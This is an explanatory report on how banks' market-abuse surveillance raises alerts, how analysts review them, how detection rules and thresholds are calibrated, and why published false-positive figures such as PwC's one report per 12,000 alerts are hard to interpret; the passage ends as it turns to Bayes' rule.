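# Human review of automated alerts in financial compliance and the false-positive problem in market abuse surveillance

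## How banks watch for market abuse and who checks the alerts

Banks and brokers use software to check orders, trades and staff messages for signs of market abuse, and employ analysts to review the alerts it produces. Very few of these alerts lead to a report to regulators. In Informa Connect's *Market abuse and surveillance* (2019), the accounting firm PwC reported that 17 banks had sent regulators one report for every 12,000 alerts in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

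An alert is a record that the software creates when activity meets a rule or scores above a set threshold. A reviewer then has to judge whether the activity might be illegal, which is often difficult because abusive and honest trading can look the same in the trading data.

### What the law forbids

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which took effect in July 2016, covers insider dealing, unlawful disclosure of inside information, and market manipulation. The consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's legal database, defines inside information as precise, non-public information about a company or financial instrument that would probably move the price significantly if it came out. A person who uses inside information to trade, or to cancel an earlier order, commits insider dealing. Passing the information on outside the normal exercise of one's job is unlawful disclosure.

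In a straightforward recent case, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2026) imposed two fines. In December 2021 Bhavesh Hirani was interim chief financial officer of Bidstack, a company that placed advertising inside video games, and knew of a major deal that Bidstack had not yet announced. Hirani told Dipesh Kerai about it, opened a trading account in Kerai's name and, with Kerai's help, bought 1.3 million Bidstack shares. The price rose by more than 125% on the announcement, and Kerai made a little over £9,000. The FCA first learned of the trading from a firm's reports. The trading record alone showed only that someone had bought a small company's shares shortly before good news, which a lucky investor might also do.

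Market manipulation is trading or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, a false signal about supply, demand or price, or that holds a price at an artificial level. Suppose a trader owns 10,000 shares and wants to sell them for more than the market will pay. The trader places large orders to buy the same share, intending to cancel them before they are filled. Other traders see what looks like demand and raise their bids. The first trader sells them the 10,000 shares and cancels the buy orders. This is called spoofing. Most cancelled orders are not spoofing. For example, a market maker, a firm that continuously quotes prices at which it will buy and sell, cancels and replaces its orders throughout the day as prices move.

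### The duty to report

Article 16 of the regulation makes market participants responsible for much of the surveillance. Exchanges and other trading venues must have systems to prevent and detect abuse, and anyone who professionally arranges or executes transactions must have systems to detect and report it. Once such a firm reasonably suspects that an order or trade could be insider dealing, manipulation or an attempt at either, it must notify the regulator without delay. FCA's *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs) and Suspicious Transaction and Order Reports (STORs)* (2019), a letter to the banks' trade body, cites the EU markets authority's view that this duty also applies to asset managers, firms that trade with their own money, and even industrial companies with a trading desk for hedging.

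The UK took the regulation into its own law at the end of 2020. The British text of Article 16, in *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), keeps the same test and names the FCA as the recipient. The lawyer Laura Ackroyd explains that the EU amendments that took effect on 5 June 2026 instead govern when companies must publish inside information.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016) requires a firm to monitor all the orders it receives and all the trades it executes, using systems that produce alerts and an appropriate level of human analysis. For each case it examines, the firm must keep for five years its reasons for filing, or not filing, a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR). It may pay an outside provider to generate the alerts, but it remains responsible for the result. According to the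 preamble, firms should not report every order that triggers an alert, because the law requires a case-by-case judgement. Reviewers are therefore expected to close some alerts without a report, and a low ratio of reports to alerts is not in itself a breach.

A STOR requires reasonable suspicion, not proof. The Commission wants the analysis to rest on facts and not on "speculation or presumption", but that leaves firms considerable discretion, which they use differently. *Governance of Market Abuse Surveillance Controls* (2021), by the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a trade body for wholesale banks, and the consultancy EY, drew on a survey of 18 members and interviews with eight. Some firms filed only late in an investigation, partly because the official form requires so much detail. Others filed early and sent further evidence as they found it, accepting that some of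 the activity they reported would turn out to have an innocent explanation. One member thought the bar for a STOR "really high". In AFME's example, a client makes a single lucrative trade just before an event moves the price. The firm would probably not file a STOR on that alone, but it might reconsider the trade if the client made another like it, or if a link to the company emerged weeks later. The number of STORs a firm files therefore depends on how much suspicion it requires before filing, as well as on how much abuse occurs in the trading it handles.

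In 2025 the FCA received 3,806 STORs, of which 3,124 concerned insider dealing and 679 concerned manipulation. About nine in ten of all the reports concerned shares. It is a little surprising that most reports concerned insider dealing, since AFME points out that trading data alone may be enough to show manipulation, whereas fully demonstrating insider dealing often requires further information. Perhaps a purchase just before an announcement is easier to notice and to explain on a form.

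Firms report suspected money laundering and other financial crime separately, in a suspicious activity report (SAR), which in the UK goes to the National Crime Agency. One trade can require both reports, because insider dealing is a civil breach of the Market Abuse Regulation and also a crime under an older statute. In its 2019 letter, the FCA said that filing either report does not remove the duty to file the other. According to the FCA's *How to report suspected market abuse as a firm or trading venue*, firms can also send it a "market observation", a lesser notice for cases such as activity they took no part in and know only a little about.

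In the United States, the brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, requires firms to review trades for signs of insider trading and manipulation and to investigate any suspect trade promptly. FINRA's *Manipulative Trading* summarises this rule. A separate federal regulation, *Reports by brokers or dealers in securities of suspicious transactions* (eCFR), requires brokers to report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau.

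### Trades, messages and payments

Trade surveillance automatically checks orders and trades for signs of market abuse. Communications surveillance automatically checks staff emails, chats and calls, often by searching for listed words, and it usually looks for other misconduct too. Each covers only part of what happens. Two outsiders who share a secret do so on their own phones, so a broker whose client trades like Kerai has little evidence beyond the trading record and whatever it knows about the client.

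AFME found that most banks kept separate teams for trades, written messages and voice communications. A reviewer with a trade alert could usually search the message archives, but these were so large and scattered across systems that searching them for more than the occasional case could be impractical. Two of the firms AFME interviewed had begun to organise reviewers by asset type or line of business instead, so that the same people would review both a trader's deals and chats.

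Transaction monitoring checks customers' payments and accounts for signs of money laundering. PwC (2019) describes a Romanian drug syndicate in Australia. One member sent money home through a series of banks and remittance agents, always in transfers of less than 10,000 Australian dollars, the threshold for a reporting requirement. Like trade surveillance, transaction monitoring generates alerts that people review, but the result is usually a suspicious activity report (SAR). Some banks have considered merging the two functions, but in 2021 AFME thought this was still some way off.

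### From order to report

The firm feeds each day's order and trade records into surveillance software, which checks them against a set of scenarios, each describing a pattern associated with a type of abuse. A match produces an alert. A first-level reviewer either records why the activity looks innocent and closes the alert, or passes it to a more senior investigator, who looks for a commercial reason for the trade. The investigator may reconstruct the order book and check whether the same thing has happened before, at the same time of day or with the same counterparty. The investigator may also ask the trading desk, but must do so carefully because the law forbids the firm to let the person under suspicion know that a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) is coming. If no innocent explanation holds up, the investigator passes the case to whoever has the authority to file, and that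 person sends the STOR to the regulator.

A case can also start without a software alert, when a trader, salesperson or whistleblower reports something odd. It then enters the same chain at the investigation stage.

FMSB's *Suspicious Transaction and Order Reporting* (2019), a statement of good practice from an industry standards body for the bond, commodity and currency markets, divides alerts into four levels by how far they get. At level 1, the first reviewer closes the alert. At level 2, the first reviewer escalates it and a colleague or manager closes it. At level 3, there is also a full investigation, and management finds no reasonable suspicion; practitioners call some of these cases near misses. At level 4, the firm files a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR). On the FMSB's wording, the first reviewer of a level 2 or level 3 case has already formed a reasonable suspicion,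 and someone more senior then decides that there is none. The duty to report without delay begins when the firm forms its suspicion, which is presumably when the people authorised to file form theirs. But that point is not clearly defined, and each further layer of approval moves it later.

Those people are typically the head of compliance or the head of surveillance. Some banks also want approval from the business. In AFME's survey, about 31% of firms consulted the heads of their trading businesses on escalated alerts before filing, while at about 44% those heads knew nothing about them. AFME warned that extra signatures could delay reports and reduce their number, and that a business head may have a conflict of interest when the suspect is an employee or an old client.

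The same worry explains where banks place their surveillance teams. Banks speak of three lines of defence: the business that takes the risks, the compliance and risk departments that oversee it, and internal audit. In *The 2026 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2026) from 1LoD, an industry events and research company, 78% of heads of market abuse surveillance reported to the head of compliance, in the second line. None reported to a chief operating officer in the business. Putting surveillance in the first line is also defensible, since people close to the traders understand what they see. But some of 1LoD's respondents recalled that the business resisted sharing information or tried to influence the inquiry when surveillance was in the first line. Many banks now split the work, with first-line analysts sorting the alerts and compliance deciding what to report.

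The teams are mostly small. Of the firms in 1LoD's survey, 60% had 20 or fewer full-time staff reviewing trade alerts each day, and 80% had 20 or fewer reviewing alerts from written messages. Another 11% had at least 100 people on trade alerts, but none had that many on written messages. Trade alerts tend to have larger teams even though there are far fewer of them. One global bank estimated for 1LoD that a bank like itself might see 650,000 message alerts a year and a tenth as many trade alerts. Software filters out many of the message alerts before a person sees them, and a trade alert can take much longer to review than an email. About 58% of trade surveillance staff work in financial centres such as London, New York or Hong Kong, close to the people who know the markets, while banks have moved about a third of the staff who review written messages to cheaper offshore sites.

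### Counting hits and misses

Measuring how well such a system works requires four counts. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 trades, 100 of them are abusive, and the software flags 10,000, with one alert each. These numbers are invented, and real abuse may be rarer or more common.

| | Abusive trades | Innocent trades | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 (true positives) | 9,920 (false positives) | 10,000 |
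| No alert | 20 (misses) | 989,980 (true negatives) | 990,000 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate, the share of trades that are abusive, is 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. Recall, the share of abusive trades that the software flags, is 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision, the share of alerts that point to real abuse, is 80 of 10,000, or 0.8%.

People often confuse two further measures based on the 9,920 false positives. In statistics, the false-positive rate is the share of innocent trades that are flagged, here about 1%, while the false discovery rate is the share of alerts that are false, here 99.2%. When people in the industry speak of a "false positive rate", they nearly always mean the second figure. A bank that reports a rate of 99% therefore means that 99% of its alerts are false, not that its software flags 99% of honest trades. The software in this example performs decently,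 catching four in five abusive trades and leaving 99% of innocent trades alone, yet only one alert in 125 identifies an abusive trade. This is because innocent trades outnumber abusive ones by 9,999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate among them produces far more false alerts than true ones.

No bank can fill in this table for its own trading, because it knows only how many alerts it had and how its reviewers sorted them. If a reviewer wrongly closes the alert on an abusive trade, the bank's records will show a false positive. If the bank sends a STOR to the regulator, it may never learn whether the suspicion was right. The share of alerts that end in a STOR is therefore only a rough proxy for precision. The bank has no such proxy for recall. The 20 missed trades raised no alert, so no reviewer looked at them, and the bank cannot calculate what share of the abuse its software catches without knowing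 how many trades it missed.

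## How rules and thresholds produce alerts

Most trade alerts come from fixed rules. A rule is a short list of conditions, such as a minimum price move, and the software raises an alert when an order, trade or message meets all of them. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (Mehta, Musgrove and colleagues, 2026) describes rules as the oldest method and still the most widely used, partly because anyone can check why a rule produced an alert. But a rule can test only what is in its data, so its writer has to describe abuse in terms of prices, sizes, times or words, and plenty of innocent activity fits the same description.

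### A rule for insider dealing

An insider buys before good news or sells before bad news, and profits when the price moves. According to the FCA's newsletter for firms, *Market Watch 79* (2024), detection models often look for the release of price-sensitive information, a significant price move, or both. The rule below requires both, plus a minimum profit. The values in all of this section's rules are invented for illustration.

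```
For each company announcement:
    move = % change in the share price, from the last close
           before the announcement to the first close after it
    If move is at least 5%, up or down:
        For each client who traded the share in the
        5 trading days before the announcement:
            profit = number of shares × price change
                     in the client's favour
            If profit is at least £10,000: raise an alert
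```

The rule has three settings: a lookback window of five trading days, a price-move threshold of 5% and a profit threshold of £10,000. Trades by two clients of Interactive Brokers (UK), an online broker, show how much the rule's results depend on these settings. In late 2014 the clients bet on rising share prices shortly before good news. They used contracts for difference, which pay a client the change in a share's price without the client owning the share. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2018) to the broker, which imposed a fine of £1,049,412, describes the trades. The last two columns show the results of the illustrative rule with its five-day window and then with a 24-hour window.

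| Trade | End of buying | Price rise | Profit | 5 trading days | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A, stock X | 3 days before the news | nearly 6% | over £440,000 | Alert | No alert |
| Client A, stock Y | Day of the news, after ten days of buying | 11% | over £870,000 | Alert | Perhaps |
| Client B, stock Z | 8 days before the news | nearly 22% | over £1,000,000 | No alert | No alert |

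The five-day window misses the most profitable of the three trades. A window of ten trading days would catch it, but would also flag roughly twice as many innocent trades. The FCA's *Market Watch 69* (2022) reported that a small number of firms used a 24-hour window, although inside information may exist for much longer than a day before its release.

Interactive Brokers used different rules, which its American affiliate had designed for the whole group. Some listed the 40 customers with the highest profits worldwide, so a very profitable British trade could be left off if enough customers elsewhere had made more. Another covered only clients with a known connection to the company whose shares they traded, such as a directorship or a holding of at least 10%. It relied on what clients declared and what the broker found in public sources when they opened their accounts. Two of the three trades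 appeared on no report. The third did, but the reviewer did not escalate it, recording that the rise in the share price explained the profit, which is also true of any successful insider purchase.

### An innocent trade, and a lower threshold

Suppose a pension fund invests in all 100 companies in a stock index. On Monday it receives new contributions and buys a little more of each, including 100,000 shares in a retailer at £4.00. On Thursday morning the retailer announces better sales than investors expected, and its shares, which had stayed at £4.00, close 6% higher at £4.24. The fund bought three trading days earlier and has made a profit of £24,000 (100,000 × £0.24). The purchase meets every condition, so the software raises an alert. The software applies the rule to each share separately, but a reviewer who looks at the fund's other 99 purchases on Monday can see at once why it bought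 the retailer's shares.

How often this happens depends on the threshold. Suppose clients without inside information make 10,000 such purchases before announcements, each worth £400,000, and the price moves follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3%. A rise of 5% is 1.67 standard deviations above the average, so about 4.8% of the announcements produce a rise at least that large, which makes 480 alerts. Suppose ten insiders also buy, and their shares rise by 2%, 3.5%, 4.5%, 5.5%, 6.5%, 7%, 8%, 9%, 11% and 12%.

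| Price-move threshold | Alerts on innocent purchases | Insiders caught |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 230 | 6 of 10 |
| 5% | 480 | 7 of 10 |
| 4% | 910 | 8 of 10 |
| 3% | 1,590 | 9 of 10 |

Each time the bank lowers the threshold by one percentage point, it catches one more insider. The first reduction adds 250 false alerts, the next 430 and the last 680, because small price moves are much more common than large ones.

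Volatile markets have a similar effect even when nobody changes the settings. If the standard deviation doubles to 6%, a rise of 5% is only 0.83 standard deviations above the average, and the same 10,000 purchases produce about 2,020 alerts instead of 480. A bank can reduce the problem by subtracting the market's movement from each share's, but this does not help when the turbulence is in a single share. In January 2021, small investors who coordinated on social media drove up the price of GameStop, an American video game retailer. According to *AIMM-X* (Neela, 2026), which proposes an alternative monitoring system, the surge overwhelmed conventional alerts based on volatility.

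### Cancelled orders and suspicious words

A rule for spoofing has to link a trade to orders on the other side of the market. The same rule can catch layering, in which the trader spreads the deceptive orders over several prices.

```
For each trade a client makes in a share:
    opposite = total size of the client's open orders in that
               share on the other side of the market
    If opposite is at least 5 times the size of the trade
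    and the client cancels at least 90% of opposite
    within 60 seconds after the trade:
        raise an alert
```

The spoofer in the earlier example, who sold 10,000 shares, would trigger an alert by cancelling buy orders for 60,000 (six times the sale) 20 seconds later. A market maker might offer to buy 1,000 shares at each of ten prices and to sell 1,000 at each of ten others. When someone buys 1,000 shares from it, it raises its buying prices slightly by cancelling all ten buy orders and placing new ones. This also meets the conditions for an alert, and an active market maker may do it hundreds of times a day.

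The accounting and consulting firm KPMG blames such alerts on systems designed to monitor human traders. Its *Transforming trade surveillance* argues that these systems, when applied to trading algorithms, flag normal quoting and miss real manipulation. KPMG sells the redesign it recommends, but its claim about normal quoting follows directly from the rule. Its claim about missed manipulation is also plausible, since a spoofer who waits 61 seconds before cancelling avoids the alert. Mehta and colleagues likewise note that manipulators imitate legitimate strategies to stay below thresholds.

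This rule also needs a record of orders that never became trades. The FCA found in 2022 that some firms were not monitoring all their cancelled and amended orders. Without data on those orders, the software cannot detect this kind of spoofing.

Rules for messages are simpler still. A basic word list works like this:

```
If a message contains any phrase on the list
    ("delete this", "call my mobile", "before it's announced")
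and the phrase is not part of a standard email footer:
    raise an alert
```

Software that searches messages for listed phrases flags a salesperson who writes "call my mobile, I'm working from home" but can miss two traders with an established arrangement who write "same as last time?" Like lowering a price threshold, adding phrases to the list catches a few more suspicious messages and many more ordinary ones. The bank can make the conditions stricter, for example by requiring a company's name within ten words of the phrase, but then it will miss a tip that leaves the name out.

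### Fitting the settings to the market

Calibration means choosing these values for a particular market or business. The FCA compares a FTSE 100 share, a share on AIM (London's market for smaller companies), a government bond and a corporate bond. The size of price move that deserves a review is usually quite different for each. A single threshold for all instruments may therefore be too high for some to produce alerts, or so low that others produce far too many.

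Suppose the standard deviation of daily price moves is 0.5% for a government bond, 1.5% for a FTSE 100 share and 5% for an AIM share. If the bank used a 5% threshold for all three, the bond would have to move ten standard deviations to trigger an alert, which would practically never happen. The AIM share would have to move only one, which on a normal distribution happens about one day in three. If the bank instead set each threshold at three standard deviations, the thresholds would be 1.5%, 4.5% and 15%.

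The spoofing rule's accuracy also depends on the trading venue. The rule assumes that other traders can see the false orders, but venues called dark pools hide orders. Cancelling a large order there is much less likely to have misled anyone, yet the rule would still produce an alert. In an auction, orders build up and then trade together at a single price, so a manipulator would withdraw the false orders before the trade rather than after it, and the rule would miss them. The FCA found that some firms' risk assessments ignored such differences.

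Many firms buy software with the rules already written. An older Oracle product sheet lists ready-made scenarios for spoofing and layering, trading ahead of material events and other abuses. Another offers hundreds of pattern variations, which a firm can adjust to its risk tolerance and available staff. The default values are a starting point for very different customers, so they are unlikely to suit any one of them closely. A threshold that works well for a broker in the shares of large American companies could give a specialist in small British ones more alerts than it can review.

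In *A Closer Look at “Effective” Surveillance*, Martin Appiah (2022), a director at the surveillance software company Eventus, warned that a tool built for exchange-traded products is unlikely to work for bonds or currencies. He quotes an earlier newsletter in which the FCA said that copying popular "out of the box" settings or other firms' average values would not necessarily satisfy the law. He also says that some firms set their thresholds partly to limit the number of alerts, which makes them more likely to miss abuse.

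It is unclear how much the software itself limits tailored calibration. In 2022 the FCA said that vendors had improved their tools for this and that some customers did not know it. KPMG wrote in 2026 that both purchased and in-house models still had limited ability to calibrate by product type, venue or execution method. Both may be right, since surveillance products differ. The FCA encourages tailoring but warns that it may increase the operational risk attached to each alert. If a bank replaces one insider-dealing rule with 12 versions for different markets, it has to maintain 12 sets of values and could make a mistake in any of them.

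### Models that estimate what is normal

The author of a rule describes abuse. An anomaly-detection model instead estimates what ordinary activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it. Neela's system is simple enough to follow by hand. For each security it tracks the daily return, the volatility of recent returns, and public attention such as news coverage and internet searches. It compares each day's value with the previous 20 trading days:

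z = (today's value − 20-day average) ÷ 20-day standard deviation

The system then adds the three z-scores, ignoring the sign of the return so that falls count as much as rises. If the total exceeds 3.0, it opens a "suspicious window", which continues while the total stays above 2.0, apart from short dips. It discards windows shorter than two days.

If a share's return has averaged zero with a standard deviation of 2%, a rise of 5% gives a z-score of 2.5. If volatility adds 0.3 and attention 0.5, the total is 3.3 and a window opens. After a turbulent month with a standard deviation of 4%, the same rise scores only 1.25, and with the same other scores no window opens. Unlike a fixed threshold of 5%, the model adjusts to a volatile period, although it will still flag the first days of the turbulence. But it can also adjust to manipulation. If someone pushes a price up and down for a month, the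 standard deviation rises and similar moves then score lower.

Neela ran the system on 24 heavily followed American securities for 2024, and it flagged 233 windows, or about ten per security. The test shows that the method runs but provides little evidence of how well it detects abuse. The attention data were simulated, and Neela acknowledges having no definitive way to tell which windows involved manipulation. The threshold is also rather low, since three measures each slightly more than one standard deviation above normal are enough to flag a window. Because the system uses only public data, it can identify an unusual week in a share but not the client who caused it.

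More elaborate models learn what normal behaviour looks like from dozens of features at once, such as the size and timing of each client's trades. Mehta and colleagues explain that these models are appealing because they don't need examples of proven abuse, which are scarce. But the models tend to produce many false alerts when normal behaviour is itself varied, and without feedback from experts they cannot separate criminal activity from the merely unusual. Such a model might correctly ignore the pension fund, which buys the same 100 shares whenever contributions arrive, but might well flag a client who sells everything to buy a house.

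If a bank has labelled examples, it can train a classifier to tell suspicious accounts from innocent ones. Mehta and colleagues tested several on 1,000 artificial accounts, some of which took part in simulated schemes to inflate a share price and sell at the top. Half of the alerts from one model, a neural network combined with a small quantum circuit, were correct when it flagged 15% of innocent accounts. The share was this high because a fifth of the accounts were suspicious. In the invented bank of the previous section, where one trade in 10,000 is abusive, about one alert in 2,500 would be correct at the same error rates.

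The label "AI" does not reliably show which method produced an alert. The "AIMM" in AIMM-X stands for "AI-driven Market Integrity Monitor", yet the system uses averages, standard deviations and cut-offs that Neela chose in advance. According to Mehta and colleagues, trade surveillance still relies mainly on static rules and simple statistical thresholds. Many alerts called "AI-flagged" therefore begin with a fixed rule, and a model may only rank or summarise them afterwards.

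Spending on AI has not yet relieved most banks of heavy alert volumes. Bacudo (2026), in *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay*, reports on a 1LoD survey in which more than 90% of institutions still had environments described as alert-heavy. False positives remained their biggest surveillance problem and had not meaningfully improved since 2024. Shield, which sells software for monitoring communications, commissioned the research.

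### Rules that fail without anyone noticing

Even a well-calibrated rule produces no alerts if its data never arrives. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* describes three unnamed firms where surveillance failed for years.

Firm A bought a new system whose insider-dealing rule needed both a significant price move and a news story to trigger an alert. Nobody had switched on the news feed, and the firm did not do the testing that would have revealed this. The illustrative rule above starts with "for each company announcement", so if the software receives no announcements, it has nothing to check and finishes without an error or an alert. Firm A received no insider-dealing alerts for more than three years, and discovered the fault only when the FCA asked about some potentially suspicious trading that the firm had not reported.

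Firm B wrote its own rule for corporate bonds. The software should have raised an alert whenever the price moved by a set percentage within a set period after a trade. Because of a coding mistake, it did so only if the firm had also traded the bond on the day the price moved. This made little difference for bonds the firm traded every day, but many bonds trade rarely. If a client bought one on Monday and its price jumped on Wednesday, the software raised no alert unless the firm also traded that bond on Wednesday.

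The mistake was hard to spot because the rule still produced a reasonable number of good alerts, some of which led to STORs, and the firm took this as evidence that the rule was sound. It found the error only after someone in the front office, which deals with clients and markets, reported a suspicious trade and compliance staff could find no matching alert.

Firm C let some clients send orders directly to an exchange, bypassing its own systems. It believed that a separate data feed carried all of those orders into its surveillance software every day, but for several years the feed did not. The software continued to produce alerts on the firm's other business, which the FCA said may have given the firm false comfort. Other firms have had similar gaps.

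Firm A could have noticed its problem by counting its alerts, because a busy broker should not go three years without an insider-dealing alert. Counting would not have helped Firm B, and would have helped Firm C only if it had broken the total down by source. Reviewing the alerts more carefully would not have helped Firm B or Firm C, because the missing trades were not among them. A simple comparison of the number of orders in the trading records with the number that reached the surveillance software would expose a gap like Firm C's. Finding a coding error like Firm B's requires running known cases through the rule. About half of the nine banks whose testing the FCA reviewed in 2023 focused mainly on calibration, which would not necessarily reveal either fault.

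These problems have continued. In its summary of the FCA's priorities for 2026, the law firm Reed Smith lists incomplete or inaccurate data feeds, ineffective calibration and weak testing among the gaps the FCA had found at some firms. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA warned wholesale banks about their data management and trading controls after failures led to undetected gaps in monitoring.

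Some failures are obvious, such as a fault in Nasdaq's surveillance software for the Asia-Pacific region, which Clancy (2026) reported in September in *Month-long power glitch hits key Apac trade surveillance tool*. Nasdaq had restored the alerts by then, but users said the tools for testing and calibrating them were still disrupted.

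## How few alerts lead to reports, and why

The ratio of one report per 12,000 alerts comes from PwC's 2019 survey of 21 banks. It is often misquoted, and it measures only how many alerts lead to reports, not how many are wrong.

### What PwC counted

The alert figures cover 17 of the banks. In twelve months, their systems raised more than 40 million alerts worldwide on trades and electronic messages combined. Staff reviewed every alert, according to PwC's account for Informa Connect.

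About 11 million of these alerts came from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and the ratio applies only to them. Dividing 11 million by 12,000 gives about 917 STORs, or 54 per bank. Software vendors often apply the ratio to all 40 million alerts, which would imply about 3,300 STORs, a number PwC did not report. A worldwide ratio would be hard to define because American brokers file SARs instead, so a global total would mix reports made under different legal tests.

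PwC also left out STORs that began with a report from the front office. This makes sense for judging the alerts, since they did not prompt those STORs. But the 17 banks therefore probably filed more than 917 STORs in the region, and the ratio understates what their surveillance arrangements as a whole produced.

The combined ratio of one in 12,000 may not describe trade alerts or message alerts very well, because the two kinds may lead to STORs at very different rates. The global bank that gave 1LoD its estimate in 2026 expected ten message alerts for every trade alert. At that proportion, the 11 million alerts in PwC's sample would be 10 million message alerts and 1 million trade alerts. If every STOR had also started from a trade alert, about one in 1,100 trade alerts would have led to a STOR, and no message alerts would have. The real difference is presumably smaller.

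One STOR can also cover several alerts. For example, a client who buys before three announcements could trigger three alerts, and the bank might describe all three purchases in a single report. The share of alerts that contributed to a STOR could therefore be somewhat higher than one in 12,000.

Fifteen of the banks had spent $737 million on developing their surveillance in the previous two years, an average of about $49 million each, so a lack of spending does not explain the result. Most were still installing or repairing systems, and none described its surveillance as purely "business as usual". The ratio therefore reflects surveillance that was still being rebuilt seven years ago.

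### Why "99.99% false" claims too much

PwC found that 99.99% of the alerts ended without a STOR. It called these alerts false positives and wrote about the effort banks spend reviewing benign trading, but an alert can end without a STOR for several reasons besides the trading being innocent.

An alert may not lead to a STOR because the reviewer is wrong, as at Interactive Brokers, or because the evidence is too thin, as in AFME's example of a single lucrative trade. A message alert may expose a breach of the bank's own rules that is unrelated to market abuse. The bank may also send the regulator a market observation instead of a STOR. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, reports that the FCA introduced this channel in 2019 and that the number of observations has since increased. None of these outcomes would appear in PwC's count of STORs.

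Practitioners made a similar complaint about the survey at the time. In *Operational Effectiveness in 2020*, published by the surveillance software company Behavox, a panel discussing PwC's results felt that false positives received too much negative attention. Its members said that many alerts closed without action had first involved a lot of questioning and digging. They had an interest in defending their teams' work, but the point is fair, because an alert can prompt a useful enquiry and still end without a report.

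The 917 STORs are not proven cases of abuse either. As A-Team Insight points out, a firm can file one before finishing its own investigation, and some of the people named in those reports had probably done nothing wrong.

A rough calculation shows how much these uncertainties matter. Suppose that half of the 917 STORs concerned real abuse, and that reviewers wrongly closed one alert in every 1,000. They would then have closed about 11,000 true alerts, out of about 11,460 in all. Almost every alert would still be false (99.9% instead of 99.99%), but the banks would have closed 12 times as many real cases as they filed STORs. The survey is therefore good evidence that the great majority of alerts are false, but very weak evidence of how many are true.

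### Newer figures

In 1LoD's 2026 survey of surveillance heads, 52% rated false positives a high challenge and 41% a medium one, more than for any other problem on its list. One global head of trade surveillance described the job as "trying to go from 99% false positives to 95%" and questioned the value of doing so.

These percentages measure opinion, which may not match how many false alerts a bank gets. A bank that had halved its false alerts since 2024 could still call them a serious problem, while one with poor alerts could have grown used to them. The survey also gives no sample size. Most of its percentages fit a sample of about 27 firms, in which case 14 rated false positives a high challenge, 11 a medium one and two a low one, and each firm would account for almost four percentage points. By comparison, 1LoD (2025) states that its survey of financial-crime teams covered more than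 25 organisations.

Comparisons over time are even weaker. 1LoD's *The 2024 Surveillance Benchmarking Survey & Report* (2024) seems, from its percentages, to cover around 20 firms. Between the two editions, the share of firms dissatisfied with their trade surveillance technology rose from 9% to 19%, which 1LoD describes as more than doubling. That is probably an increase from two firms to five, and some of it could easily come from different banks answering.

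Vendors helped to pay for the survey. One edition of the 2026 report names the compliance software company MCO as co-sponsor. Global Relay, another sponsor, sells message archiving and presented the results in its *Regulatory Wrap episode 81* (2026). A sponsor that sells a remedy for false positives benefits when a survey finds that they are the industry's worst problem. The finding may still be right, and the regulator has described many of the same weaknesses, but the sponsors' interest is a reason to look closely at how the questions and headlines were worded.

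Some of 1LoD's headline findings conflict with its more detailed results. According to the opening summary, 67% of banks consider surveillance across several communication channels a major challenge, but according to the later discussion, two-thirds consider it a low one. Another headline is that almost a quarter of banks believe their surveillance does not manage market abuse risk effectively. That figure comes from the 22% who answered no when asked whether they had enough budget to build and maintain a function that could do so. When 1LoD asked banks directly whether their surveillance was effective enough to detect future abuse, 93% were confident or very confident.

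The research that Shield publicised in September 2026 appears to be the same survey, so the two publications should count as one piece of evidence. Bacudo reports the same 52% for false positives, 41% for budgets, 37% for data access, 37% for old systems and 7% for regulatory pressure. The "more than 90%" of institutions with alert-heavy environments is probably the sum of the 52% and the 41%.

In a press release for a new product, Shield (2026) cites April 2026 results from a newer PwC survey, which found that fewer than 0.02% of alerts go beyond first-level review and that the average firm spends nearly 50,000 analyst hours a year on that review. Escalation comes before reporting, so the 0.02% figure cannot show whether the ratio of STORs to alerts has improved since 2019. The two figures are compatible, though. If one alert in 5,000 is escalated and one in 12,000 leads to a STOR, then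 about two in five escalated alerts end in a report, which seems plausible. But two in five is not a reliable estimate, because the surveys differ in year and perhaps in region and in the banks taking part.

A-Team Insight's *New White Paper* summarises interviews with executives at 16 firms, commissioned by the vendor Saifr. The firms consistently put the false-positive rate for message alerts above 90%, with many in the high 90s and some at 99%. One global institution scanned about 5.5 million messages a day and raised alerts on 0.1% of them, or about 5,500.

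A false-positive rate of 99% implies 100 times as many true alerts as PwC's 99.99%. If 99% of that institution's alerts were false, the remaining 1% would be 55 genuine cases a day, or nearly 14,000 in a working year. The FCA received only 3,806 STORs from all firms in 2025. People who quote 99% must therefore count much more than reportable market abuse as genuine, perhaps any breach of company policy or any message that deserved a second look. They can't mean escalation in PwC's sense either, since its newer survey found that more than 99.98% of alerts stop at the first level.

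Two banks that both report "99% false positives" may therefore be describing quite different systems. Comparing them requires knowing what each bank counts as a true alert, whether it includes messages, and whether it counts alerts before or after software has filtered them.

### A comparison with money laundering

People who work to prevent money laundering usually quote lower false-positive rates. Irwin (2026), in *Under AMLA, 95% false positives become a regulator's problem*, puts the rate at 95% for anti-money-laundering checks. Irwin works for Shufti, which sells identity checks, and the figure is better read as an industry rule of thumb than as a measurement.

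If it means that 95% of alerts end without a SAR, then one alert in 20 leads to a report, 600 times PwC's rate for market abuse. Part of the gap may be real. A SAR can concern the proceeds of almost any crime, so a payment can be reportable for many more reasons than a trade can. Transaction monitoring can also draw on what the bank knows about a customer's income and business. But a higher reporting rate does not prove better detection, because it also depends on how much suspicion a bank requires before filing a SAR or STOR.

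Better data may become available. About forty European institutions were due to submit data to the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority by 22 April 2026. The authority will use it to calibrate its models for selecting the firms it supervises directly from 2028. No comparable exercise exists for market abuse alerts, and the best public figures on them still come from accountants and vendors.

### How rare abuse produces false alerts

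These ratios could result from bad software or from a low base rate. The low base rate is why only one alert in 125 was true at the invented bank with 1,000,000 trades. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, relates the share of alerts that are true to the base rate and the software's accuracy, and so shows how accurate the software would have to be to overcome a low base rate.

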